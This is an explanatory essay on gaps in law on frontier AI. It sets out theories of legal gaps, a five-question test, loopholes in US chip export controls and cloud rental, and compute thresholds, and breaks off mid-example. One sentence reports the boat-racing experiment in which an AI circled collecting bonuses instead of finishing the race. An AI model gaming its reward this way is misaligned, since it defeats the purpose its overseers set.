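# Lacuna or loophole: gaps in the law on frontier AI systems, and the fix each one needs

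## What lacunae and loopholes are, and which rules now apply to frontier AI

A lacuna in the law is a matter on which no binding rule exists, though there is a serious case that one should. Filling it requires a new rule. A loophole is a way to stay within the wording of an existing rule while defeating its purpose, so the fix is to repair that rule. People tend to use the two words interchangeably in debates about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

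*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills that American state lawmakers introduced in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. Almost 150 became law, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to biased decision-making software. Laws aimed at the companies that build frontier models are much rarer. Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive one in 2026, after California and New York, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The European Union has its own statute, the US government controls exports of advanced chips, and much of the rest depends on developers' promises. Rules this fragmented are bound to leave some conduct uncovered. It is often hard for outsiders to tell whether that happened because nobody wrote a rule or because somebody found a way around one.

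### The two words

A block of flats might have house rules from 1995 that cover pets, noise and bicycles on the stairs. These rules have a lacuna because they don't cover charging electric scooters in the hallway, although the batteries can catch fire. A resident who charges a scooter there is neither breaking a rule nor evading one.

Suppose a supermarket sells coffee at half price, with a sign that limits the offer to one jar per purchase. A customer uses a loophole by buying six jars in six separate purchases. Each purchase complies with the sign, but the limit no longer restricts how many jars a customer can buy at half price.

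Reference works disagree about how loopholes relate to lacunae. Merriam-Webster's dictionary lists an omission in a text, alongside an ambiguity, among the things that allow people to evade a statute, so by its definition a loophole can simply be a gap that somebody uses. In Wikipedia's entry on loopholes, a loophole requires a defect in an existing law, whereas a lacuna is the absence of any law on the issue. The definitions at the top follow Wikipedia's narrower usage, which is more useful for frontier AI because it separates cases where there is a rule to work with from cases where there is none. The wider usage has some merit, since every loophole involves some missing words (the supermarket left out "per customer").

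*A few rare remarks on legal gaps* (Koszowski, 2013) uses three kinds of gap that the legal literature commonly distinguishes. In a gap *extra legem* (outside the law), no rule covers the case. In a gap *intra legem* (inside the law), a rule exists but nobody can apply it without a further rule. In a gap *contra legem* (against the law), a rule covers the case but gives a result that seems wrong. None of these is quite a loophole, because they all describe the state of the rules, and a loophole also depends on what somebody does with them.

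### Whether law can have gaps at all

Some legal theorists deny that lacunae exist. The best known, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, held that the law permits whatever it does not forbid. On this view, every possible act already has a legal status. If no rule forbids a company to train a certain model, the company may train it, and a judge who hears a complaint about the training has a legal basis for dismissing it.

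Lawyers still often talk about gaps, and Kelsen, as *Legal Gaps* (Chiassoni 2022) describes him, thought this talk was a fiction. In his view, judges and jurists who announce a gap have found a rule they dislike and would rather present as missing. He held to this even when a constitution provides for an elected official but lays down no procedure for the election. He thought such a constitution leaves the procedure to the discretion of those who run the election, though many lawyers would call the omission a gap.

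The Oxford philosopher Joseph Raz agreed with Kelsen about silence, but he accepted that the law has gaps where its terms are vague, and where its rules conflict and nothing settles which one wins. *Raz on Gaps* discusses another, more surprising source of gaps. On Raz's account, judges have discretion whenever the law appeals to moral considerations. English courts can refuse to enforce an immoral contract, so the account seems to put a great many contracts in doubt, yet English lawyers know that many contracts are conclusively binding.

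Where the law is merely silent, however, Raz thought that a gap was logically impossible. The argument is short:

1. Let R stand for "the law conclusively requires this act".
2. The law permits a person to leave the act undone exactly when R is false. This is how Raz defines what he calls a conclusive permission.
3. A gap from silence would be a case where the law neither requires the act nor permits anyone to leave it undone.
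4. In such a case R would be false (the law does not require the act) and also not false (the law does not permit the omission). That is a contradiction, so no such case can exist.

Bulygin (2002), in *El silencio del derecho*, answers that this argument dismisses gaps too easily. It depends entirely on the definition in its second step. If "permitted" means only "not prohibited", then the principle that whatever is not prohibited is permitted means only that whatever is not prohibited is not prohibited. Bulygin compares it to the sentence "it is not true that it is raining if and only if it is not raining", which is correct but contains no information about the weather.

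Bulygin thinks the argument leaves out a distinction between two ways the law can permit something. If a town has no rule about flying kites on the beach, people may fly them in the weak sense that nothing forbids it. If a second town has a bylaw that expressly allows kites, people there may fly them in a strong sense. The difference doesn't show in daily life, but it appears when each town adopts a ban. The ban is consistent with the first town's existing rules but contradicts the second town's bylaw. So only the second town had regulated kites before the ban, and Raz's definition doesn't distinguish the two cases.

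The new Illinois law on frontier AI contains a small example of a strong permission. The statute penalizes large developers for materially false or misleading statements about how they carry out their own safety plans. But it exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, another law firm's summary. Legislators who wanted to punish such honest mistakes would have to repeal the exemption, whereas they would have no exemption to repeal before regulating a matter the statute never mentions.

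Raz also argued that if one party claims a service from another and no law gives a right to it, the judge should reject the claim, so the dispute has a legal answer. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, replies that judges have a duty to reject such claims only if someone has laid it down as a rule, because the duty does not follow from the meaning of the word "permitted". Criminal law usually includes a rule that there is no crime without a law, and Article 19 of Argentina's constitution expressly permits whatever the law does not prohibit. Other branches of law often have no such rule. In a civil case, Navarro notes, there is no reason to assume that a judge must refuse compensation for every wrong that no statute specifically forbade in advance.

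*Mind the (Legal) Gap. Completeness and Closure of Normative Systems* reports a more recent defence of completeness by the theorists Juan Ruiz Manero and Juan Carlos Bayón. They argue that the rules addressed to judges are always complete, even where the rules addressed to everyone else are not, so a court always has a rule to follow.

They may well be right, but lacunae in the sense that matters for policy would remain. A court can nearly always decide a case, even if no lawmaker has ever taken a position on the conduct. When people complain that the law has nothing on some dangerous use of AI, they are usually worried that a judge will dismiss the case, not that the judge will be unable to decide it.

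### Gaps relative to a set of rules

Bulygin's own theory, developed with Carlos Alchourrón in *Normative Systems* (1971), defines a gap more exactly. It starts with a set of rules, a list of possible cases and a list of possible answers. A gap is a listed case to which the rules attach no answer.

Chiassoni gives an example with two rules: citizens must pay income tax, and farmers must not. The two properties, being a citizen and being a farmer, combine into four cases.

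| Case | Rule for citizens | Rule for farmers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen and farmer | Must pay | Must not pay | Contradiction |
| Citizen, not a farmer | Must pay | No answer | Must pay |
| Farmer, not a citizen | No answer | Must not pay | Must not pay |
| Neither | No answer | No answer | Gap |

The bottom row counts as a gap only if people who are neither citizens nor farmers belong on the list of cases. One could equally list only the people whom at least one of the rules mentions. The bottom row would then disappear and the rules would have no gap, though they would still contradict each other about citizens who farm. Somebody has to decide which cases the rules ought to deal with, because logic alone does not determine which list is right.

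Similarly, a statute on very large AI models does not cover small ones, but this is a gap only if small models are part of the problem the statute was meant to solve. The definition of a lacuna therefore includes a serious case that a rule should exist. Without that condition, every unregulated activity would count as a lacuna.

Alchourrón and Bulygin also describe two difficulties that can be mistaken for missing rules. In a "gap of recognition", a rule exists, but its terms are too vague to settle the case. Chiassoni gives the example of a law against "sacrilegious contracts" and two people who make a deal on a Sunday. In a "gap of knowledge", the rule is clear, but facts needed to apply it are missing. Courts deal with missing facts through presumptions and burdens of proof. For instance, if a regulator cannot find out how much computing power went into a model, a legal threshold for computing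 power is still clear, and the regulator needs better evidence rather than a new threshold.

### A missing rule and a bad rule

Kelsen's suspicion that people say "gap" when they mean "rule I dislike" is worth taking seriously even if real gaps exist. Alchourrón and Bulygin call such cases "axiological gaps". Guastini (2008), in *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin*, distinguishes an axiological gap, where the law provides a bad solution, from a case where it provides none.

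Suppose a criminal code punishes all assisted suicide with ten years in prison, and a doctor helps a terminally ill patient to die. The code covers the case, so no rule is missing in the ordinary sense. But the legislature may never have thought about such patients, and might have treated them differently if it had. The code lacks a distinction between these cases and other assisted suicides. A law can also have the opposite fault and draw a distinction that it arguably should not, such as by giving paid parental leave only to mothers.

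Theorists disagree about who should fix gaps and bad rules. The Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio thought that judges could generally fill true gaps, but that bad rules were a matter for the legislature. Alchourrón and Bulygin thought that judges could fix bad rules too, and usually did. On their account, the judge first reads the rule more narrowly, so that it covers only non-therapeutic assisted suicide. This creates a gap, which the judge then fills with a new rule for the doctor's case.

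Whether a bad rule counts as a gap in the law depends largely on the standard used to judge it. Chiassoni lists six standards, including what the legislature actually intended, what it would have intended had it thought of the case, the apparent purpose of the rule, the constitution, and the critic's own morality. Using the rule's purpose is somewhat controversial, but it ties the criticism to something lawmakers set out to do. If critics use their own morality instead, every policy disagreement becomes a gap.

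The Illinois law caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Someone could reasonably criticize the rule because the fine is too low to deter anyone, but that would not show that a rule is missing or that anyone has got around one.

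### Five questions

These distinctions can be boiled down to a test of five questions:

1. Does any binding rule address the matter?
2. Does the wording of the rule reach the conduct?
3. Does the purpose of the rule reach the conduct?
4. Was the omission deliberate?
5. Did the party arrange its conduct to fall outside the rule?

If no binding rule addresses the matter, the classification depends on the fourth question. The absence of a rule is a deliberate omission if lawmakers considered the matter and chose to leave it unregulated, and a lacuna if they made no such choice and there is a serious case for a rule.

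If a rule's wording plainly covers the conduct, a party that disobeys it commits a breach, which is an enforcement problem rather than a gap in the law. If people could reasonably disagree about whether the wording covers the conduct, the rule has uncertain scope.

In the remaining cases, the rule's wording does not cover the conduct. If its purpose does not cover the conduct either, the rule is about something else, and we return to the first question. If its purpose does cover the conduct, and nobody left the conduct out deliberately, the rule is under-inclusive, meaning that it covers less than it was made to cover. An under-inclusive rule becomes a loophole when a party arranges its conduct to take advantage of the difference.

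All six verdicts can arise under a single parking sign. Suppose a town wants to keep some parking bays free for shoppers, so it puts up a sign that reads "No car may stand in any of these bays for more than two hours".

| Conduct | Rule on the matter? | Wording reaches it? | Purpose reaches it? | Left out deliberately? | Arranged to fall outside? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car stays in one bay for five hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Breach |
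| A camper van stays all day, and it is unclear whether it is a "car" | Yes | Arguable | Yes | – | – | Uncertain scope |
| A boat trailer stays for a week; its owner never saw the sign | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Under-inclusive rule |
| A driver moves a car to the next bay every two hours, all day | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Loophole |
| A motorcycle stays all day; the council had voted to leave motorcycles out | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | – | Deliberate omission |
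| Delivery robots wait on the pavement and block wheelchairs; no rule covers them | No | – | – | No | – | Lacuna |

A rule can apply to an AI system without mentioning AI, as an example from Curl and Rozenshtein's survey of AI laws shows. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media sites to build a facial recognition system. People sued it under several states' privacy laws, including an Illinois statute on biometric data, and the case settled for $50 million. Someone who searched only for statutes with "artificial intelligence" in the title would have missed these laws and wrongly concluded that there was a lacuna.

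Other states have dealt with the milder faults in the table. California amended its consumer privacy act to make clear that it covers personal information in the output of AI systems, which is how legislatures fix uncertain scope. Tennessee extended artists' publicity rights to AI-generated voices because the older right was too narrow. Virginia did not overlook discrimination by AI systems, since its legislature passed a bill on the subject and the governor vetoed it.

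The fourth and fifth questions are the hardest because both are about what people had in mind. Vetoes, deleted clauses and recorded debates are good evidence that an omission was deliberate. An empty record is poor evidence either way. It also matters exactly what the lawmakers considered. The town council chose to leave out motorcycles, but that doesn't mean it chose to leave out drivers who move their cars from bay to bay.

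A deliberate omission is also weaker than the strong permission in Bulygin's argument. *The Gaps in Legal Systems* (Verenich, 2017) explains that a strong permission requires an authority to have considered the act and issued a rule allowing it. A legislature that drops a clause has considered the act but issued no rule. A later legislature can therefore regulate the matter without contradicting any existing rule, though it will have to explain the change.

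On the fifth question, companies rarely say that they designed a product to escape a rule, and they often have commercial reasons for the same design. Two companies may do the same thing, one to escape the rule and the other by chance. Under the test, the first case is a loophole and the second is an under-inclusive rule, although the defect in the text is the same.

The answers to the second and third questions depend on how one reads the rule. Guastini gives the example of a constitution under which the president may veto laws. Read literally, this covers every law, including laws that amend the constitution. But a jurist might argue that the purpose of the veto is to stop unconstitutional laws, and that an amendment cannot violate the constitution because it changes it. On this reading, the clause covers only ordinary laws, and the constitution has no rule on vetoes of amendments. The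 jurist therefore sees a missing rule where the literal reader sees, at worst, a bad one. Guastini concludes that one cannot tell the two kinds of gap apart without interpretation.

The same thing can happen with the parking sign. A judge who favours purposive interpretation, which means reading a rule in light of its purpose, might hold that a boat trailer counts as a "car". The rule would then no longer be under-inclusive, even though the sign hadn't changed. So the five questions are a working tool, not settled doctrine. No court is obliged to use them, and two careful people can reach different verdicts on the same facts. The questions show where they disagree, for instance about a rule's purpose or somebody's motives.

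### The rules in December 2026

Several rules on frontier AI depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose AI models apply only to those "with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine their providers followed a year later. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

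The three American state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must, among other things, publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit severe risks from their models.

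Illinois's law is the newest of the three. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, its rules on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers take effect on January 1, 2027, and its rules on safety frameworks and audits take effect a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Greenberg Traurig points out that it gives private individuals no right to sue.

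Davis Wright Tremaine also argues that the three states have together created a national standard in practice, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere. That is plausible, but in December 2026 it is still mostly a forecast, because only California's law is in force.

At the federal level, the Commerce Department administers export controls on advanced chips, and the president issued an executive order on AI in June 2026. An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind a private company only where a statute already gives the government that power. Developers have also made voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no statute requires, such as those leading companies made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

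| Instrument | Who is bound | From | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Providers that place such models on the EU market; extra duties for models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Published July 2025 | None of its own; the Act's fines still apply |
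| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, chiefly large ones | January 1, 2026 | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, chiefly large ones | January 1, 2027 | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, chiefly large ones | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
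| US executive order | Federal agencies; companies only where a statute allows | June 2026 | None of its own against developers |
| US chip export controls | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the listed chips | October 2022, with later revisions | Civil fines and loss of export privileges; prison for willful violations |
| Voluntary commitments | Developers that made them | 2023 onward | None for breaking the promise as such; consumer protection law may apply if the promise was deceptive |

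## Chip export controls: a limit that was designed around, and rented computing that it did not mention

American export controls on advanced chips make a good first case because they have contained both kinds of gap. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used them to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence to send the most powerful chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, responded by designing weaker versions that needed no licence. Meanwhile, Chinese companies rented the powerful chips in other countries, which the controls barely restricted for years.

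### Three chips designed around two limits

The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The transfer speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly pass results to one another, and a chip's processing power goes unused while it waits for data.

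Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same score and a link speed of 400. The company told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test for reduced export control and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. In 2023 Nvidia sold a version of its newer H100 with slower links as the H800.

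In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule. The revision dropped the condition on link speed, so a high processing score was now enough on its own. The score's official name became "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of each operation)

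A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Including it gives a chip a similar score whether it performs many operations on short numbers or fewer on long ones.

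Nvidia's specifications for the A800 list 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia counts multiplications and additions separately, so this is 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second, and the TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. That is above 4,800, so the A800 now needed a licence however slow its links were.

BIS also anticipated that a company might sell several small chips to do the work of one large one, so it added "performance density", the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A lower tier of the rule covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 unless their density was very low, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density was at least 3.2.

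Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under both lines. It was much weaker than the H100 for training, but its memory was faster. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip runs trained models, so the H20 was quite good at running them.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Link speed | Licence for China under 2022 limits? | Under 2023 limits? |
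|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 trillion | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 trillion | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

In April 2025 the government wrote to tell Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. The government did not change the published thresholds. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion.

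By the five-question test, the A800 and H800 are loopholes, because a binding rule existed and its wording did not cover them. The A800 had the same processing score as the chip that the government had just restricted, and it is hard to believe that officials trying to limit China's computing power were indifferent to that. This weakens the objection that a threshold exists to tell companies what they may sell, so a company that stays under it is simply obeying. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told a defence forum in December 2023 that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular line in a way that enabled AI, she would control it the very next day.

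The two conditions in the 2022 rule also left out fast gaming cards, which do not need such fast links. Even if BIS left those out on purpose, it may not have meant to leave out data-centre chips. On the fifth question, Nvidia made the A800 for the Chinese market and described it in terms of the government's test.

The H20 is harder to classify. It had about 15% of the H100's processing performance, and officials may well have been content for China to buy chips that weak. But it is a loophole if the controls were also meant to limit how well Chinese companies could run their models. The government's aims have also shifted since then. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips. A seller who designs a chip to avoid needing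 a licence that the government is now willing to grant defeats less of the rule's purpose.

The fix for a loophole like this is to repair the measure, as BIS did in 2023, but that took a year and Nvidia had a new design soon afterwards. The 2025 letter was a faster repair because BIS already had the power to require a licence by notifying a company directly. The letter could also describe the features that made the H20 useful, whereas the published rule only set a score for the chip to stay under.

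### Subsidiaries of listed companies

BIS also keeps a list of companies, the Entity List, to which exporters may not send many American goods without a licence. The requirement traditionally applied to the listed company but not to subsidiaries that were separate legal entities, so a listed company could order through an unlisted subsidiary.

BIS published a fix on September 30, 2025. Under the "50% affiliates rule", the restrictions on listed companies also apply to any company they own at least half of, directly or through other companies. Stakes held by different listed companies are added together, so if two of them own 30% and 25% of a third company, the rule covers it because the total is 55%. If they own 30% and 19%, the rule doesn't cover it, but BIS treats a large minority stake as a warning sign that the exporter should look into.

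The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China made a matching concession by suspending its own controls on 16 American entities for another two months.

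Before September 2025 this was an under-inclusive rule, and it became a loophole whenever a listed company used a subsidiary to get around the list. The government has since written a rule and suspended it for now, so the present gap is a deliberate omission. Better drafting would not close it; the government would have to decide that the rule is worth more than what it gets from the truce.

The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips, because a separate control depends on where the buyer has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, explains that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to send these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is located. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore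 is covered even if neither company is on the Entity List. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), the agency added that the guidance does not require genuine data centre operators to stop using chips they already have.

### Smuggling

Suppose a trader in Singapore buys a few hundred H100s, labels the crates as office equipment and ships them to Shenzhen without a licence. This breaches the export controls, which forbid exporting listed chips to China without a licence. No rule is missing, and the trader has not found a way to stay within the wording, so smuggling of this kind is not proof that the controls are full of holes, although people sometimes cite it as such. Another prohibition would achieve nothing, because the government's difficulty is finding out where the chips are.

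The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, is aimed at this difficulty. Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that helps reveal whether someone has diverted exported chips. This could be software that checks a chip's location, or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random, since an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the objection is sensible, and it concerns enforcement rather than the scope of the law. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. In November negotiators were still discussing the Chip Security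 Act as part of that bill.

The government can also make the controls harder to breach by requiring a licence earlier in the supply chain. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

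Johnson also mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed. Some of the chips may have gone to China. Sending them there without a licence would have breached the controls. The legal position was very different if the chips stayed in another country and Chinese customers used them over the internet, because the controls did not mention rented computing.

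### Renting chips abroad

Suppose that in 2024 a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s and installed them near Kuala Lumpur. A developer in Shanghai rented them over the internet for three months, trained a model and downloaded it. No chip entered China, but the developer got much of the benefit of owning them.

The controls generally allowed this because the underlying statute covers items that move or change hands. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items, meaning goods, software and technology. The Malaysian company keeps its chips and sells time on them, which is a service. Similarly, a law against exporting telescopes would not obviously stop a foreign astronomer from booking a night's observing on one.

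BIS itself read the law this way. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it said that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also took the view that a company did not export a program by letting foreigners use it on an American server, provided that they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

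Some rules applied to remote access, but there was no general rule on renting computing. Freshfields points out that giving someone abroad access to controlled technology can count as an export, and that Americans who support certain activities may need a licence. BIS has also used licence conditions to restrict remote access. Under its January 2026 policy, published in the Federal Register, buyers of certain chips in China must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

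The Remote Access Security Act would supply the missing power by adding "remote access" to the exports, re-exports and transfers that BIS can already control. The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item through a network connection from somewhere other than where the item is. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, a condition that Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* mentions too.

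The bill by itself would not ban any rental. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which chips, countries and uses need a licence. It could control only large clusters that developers use for training, or a much wider range of cloud services.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). An earlier version, introduced in 2024, had stalled in the Senate. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) announced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July, when Freshfields gave it a "meaningful chance" of becoming law, either by itself or as part of the defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services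 Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), and Rehman expected the final text in December.

The Senate's version of the bill may need more work. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that this version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. If that is right, Congress would be filling one gap with a rule that misses some of the services it should cover.

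### The November 2026 rule

BIS did not wait for Congress. On November 19, 2026 it put into force a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", as Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reported. Its stated aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop people from circumventing the chip controls through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI, since an executive order now tells federal agencies to use that term.)

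The rule keeps the existing definition of an export and adds a licence requirement. A seller needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP above 12,000,000, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 each, so the sale of chips for the rental near Kuala Lumpur would now need a licence if the seller knew about the plan.

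Morrison Foerster adds that the rule also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has, for instance by taking on a large Chinese customer. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat relies on BIS's power to deny an operator more chips. Its power over the rental itself is less clear.

Some rentals seem to fall outside the rule. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, nobody exports the chips or transfers them within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over this case, because the Act's definition depends on where the user is. Two members of Congress have proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, under which American cloud providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*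 (2026) quotes one of them, Josh Gottheimer, on adversaries who "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy".

### Is the "cloud loophole" a loophole?

Most people in Washington call this the "cloud loophole". Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored the House bill, told the House that the export controls had a "major loophole" and explained that physical export controls do not apply to remote access. His explanation describes a lacuna better than a loophole. Representative Gabe Amo, who spoke for the Democrats, called it a gap and noted that the regulations date from a time when remote access was not an acute threat. Latham & Watkins more cautiously call it "what some perceive as a gap".

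The disagreement is about how to describe "the matter" in the first of the five questions. If the matter is China's access to advanced computing power, a binding rule addresses it. The rule's purpose covers rentals but its wording does not, so a Chinese developer who rents chips because it cannot buy them is using a loophole. If the matter is the remote use of chips, no general rule addressed it before November 2026, so the gap was a lacuna.

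The second description is more useful because it points to the right fix. Even if BIS kept lowering its thresholds for chips, a company that only rents out computing time would still not be exporting anything. The gap also does not appear to be deliberate. BIS considered cloud computing in 2009 and left it alone, but it was saying what its regulations covered, not that rentals should be free of control. Lawler told the House that the export laws had not accounted for changing technology.

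The gap on rented computing is therefore a lacuna, which BIS has partly filled since November by attaching a condition to the sale of the chips. Rentals that involve no such sale or transfer still need a new rule, and BIS probably needs a new power from Congress to write one.

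## Thresholds of computing power and revenue: models that fall just outside

The chip controls depend on how fast a chip can calculate, while the laws on frontier developers depend on how much computing power was used to train a model and, in three American states, also on the developer's revenue. A developer just below one of these thresholds escapes some or all of the duties, even if its model is as dangerous as those above it.

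### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers worry mainly about a model's abilities, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, but a law based on abilities may apply too late. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it, or even released it. By then someone may have misused or stolen it. Developers know roughly how much computing a training run will need before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips. Models trained with more computing have generally been more capable, and very few companies can afford the largest runs, so a high threshold doesn't affect anyone else. Belfield assumes that this pattern will continue, and accepts that the case for computing thresholds would be much weaker if it didn't.

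Training compute is therefore a stand-in for danger. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, calls a rule "misspecified" when it relies on a stand-in that fails to serve the rule's purpose. Such a rule may miss conduct it was meant to cover (under-inclusive) or catch conduct it was not (over-inclusive). The term "misspecified" comes from AI research. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an AI system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race.

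American export controls on supercomputers were both too broad and too narrow. To keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons designers, the government in 1991 defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, so the limit blocked sales of machines that foreign buyers could get elsewhere. Officials raised it to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 85,000 million by the end of 2000. Meanwhile, people had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. No limit on a single machine could stop that, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

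According to the article, thresholds for training compute will probably become outdated in the same way. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5. Cheaper computing accounts for part of the drop, and it allows more unremarkable models to cross a fixed threshold. The rest came from better methods, which allow more capable models to stay below it.

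### The lines, and a model between them

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can try to rebut by showing that its model cannot match the most advanced ones. The 10^26-operation threshold in California, New York and Illinois also appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. The three states' $500 million revenue threshold applies to the preceding calendar year and includes revenue from a developer's affiliates.

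The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula for the training compute of a typical large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two to process the token and about four to work out how to correct the parameters.

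Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

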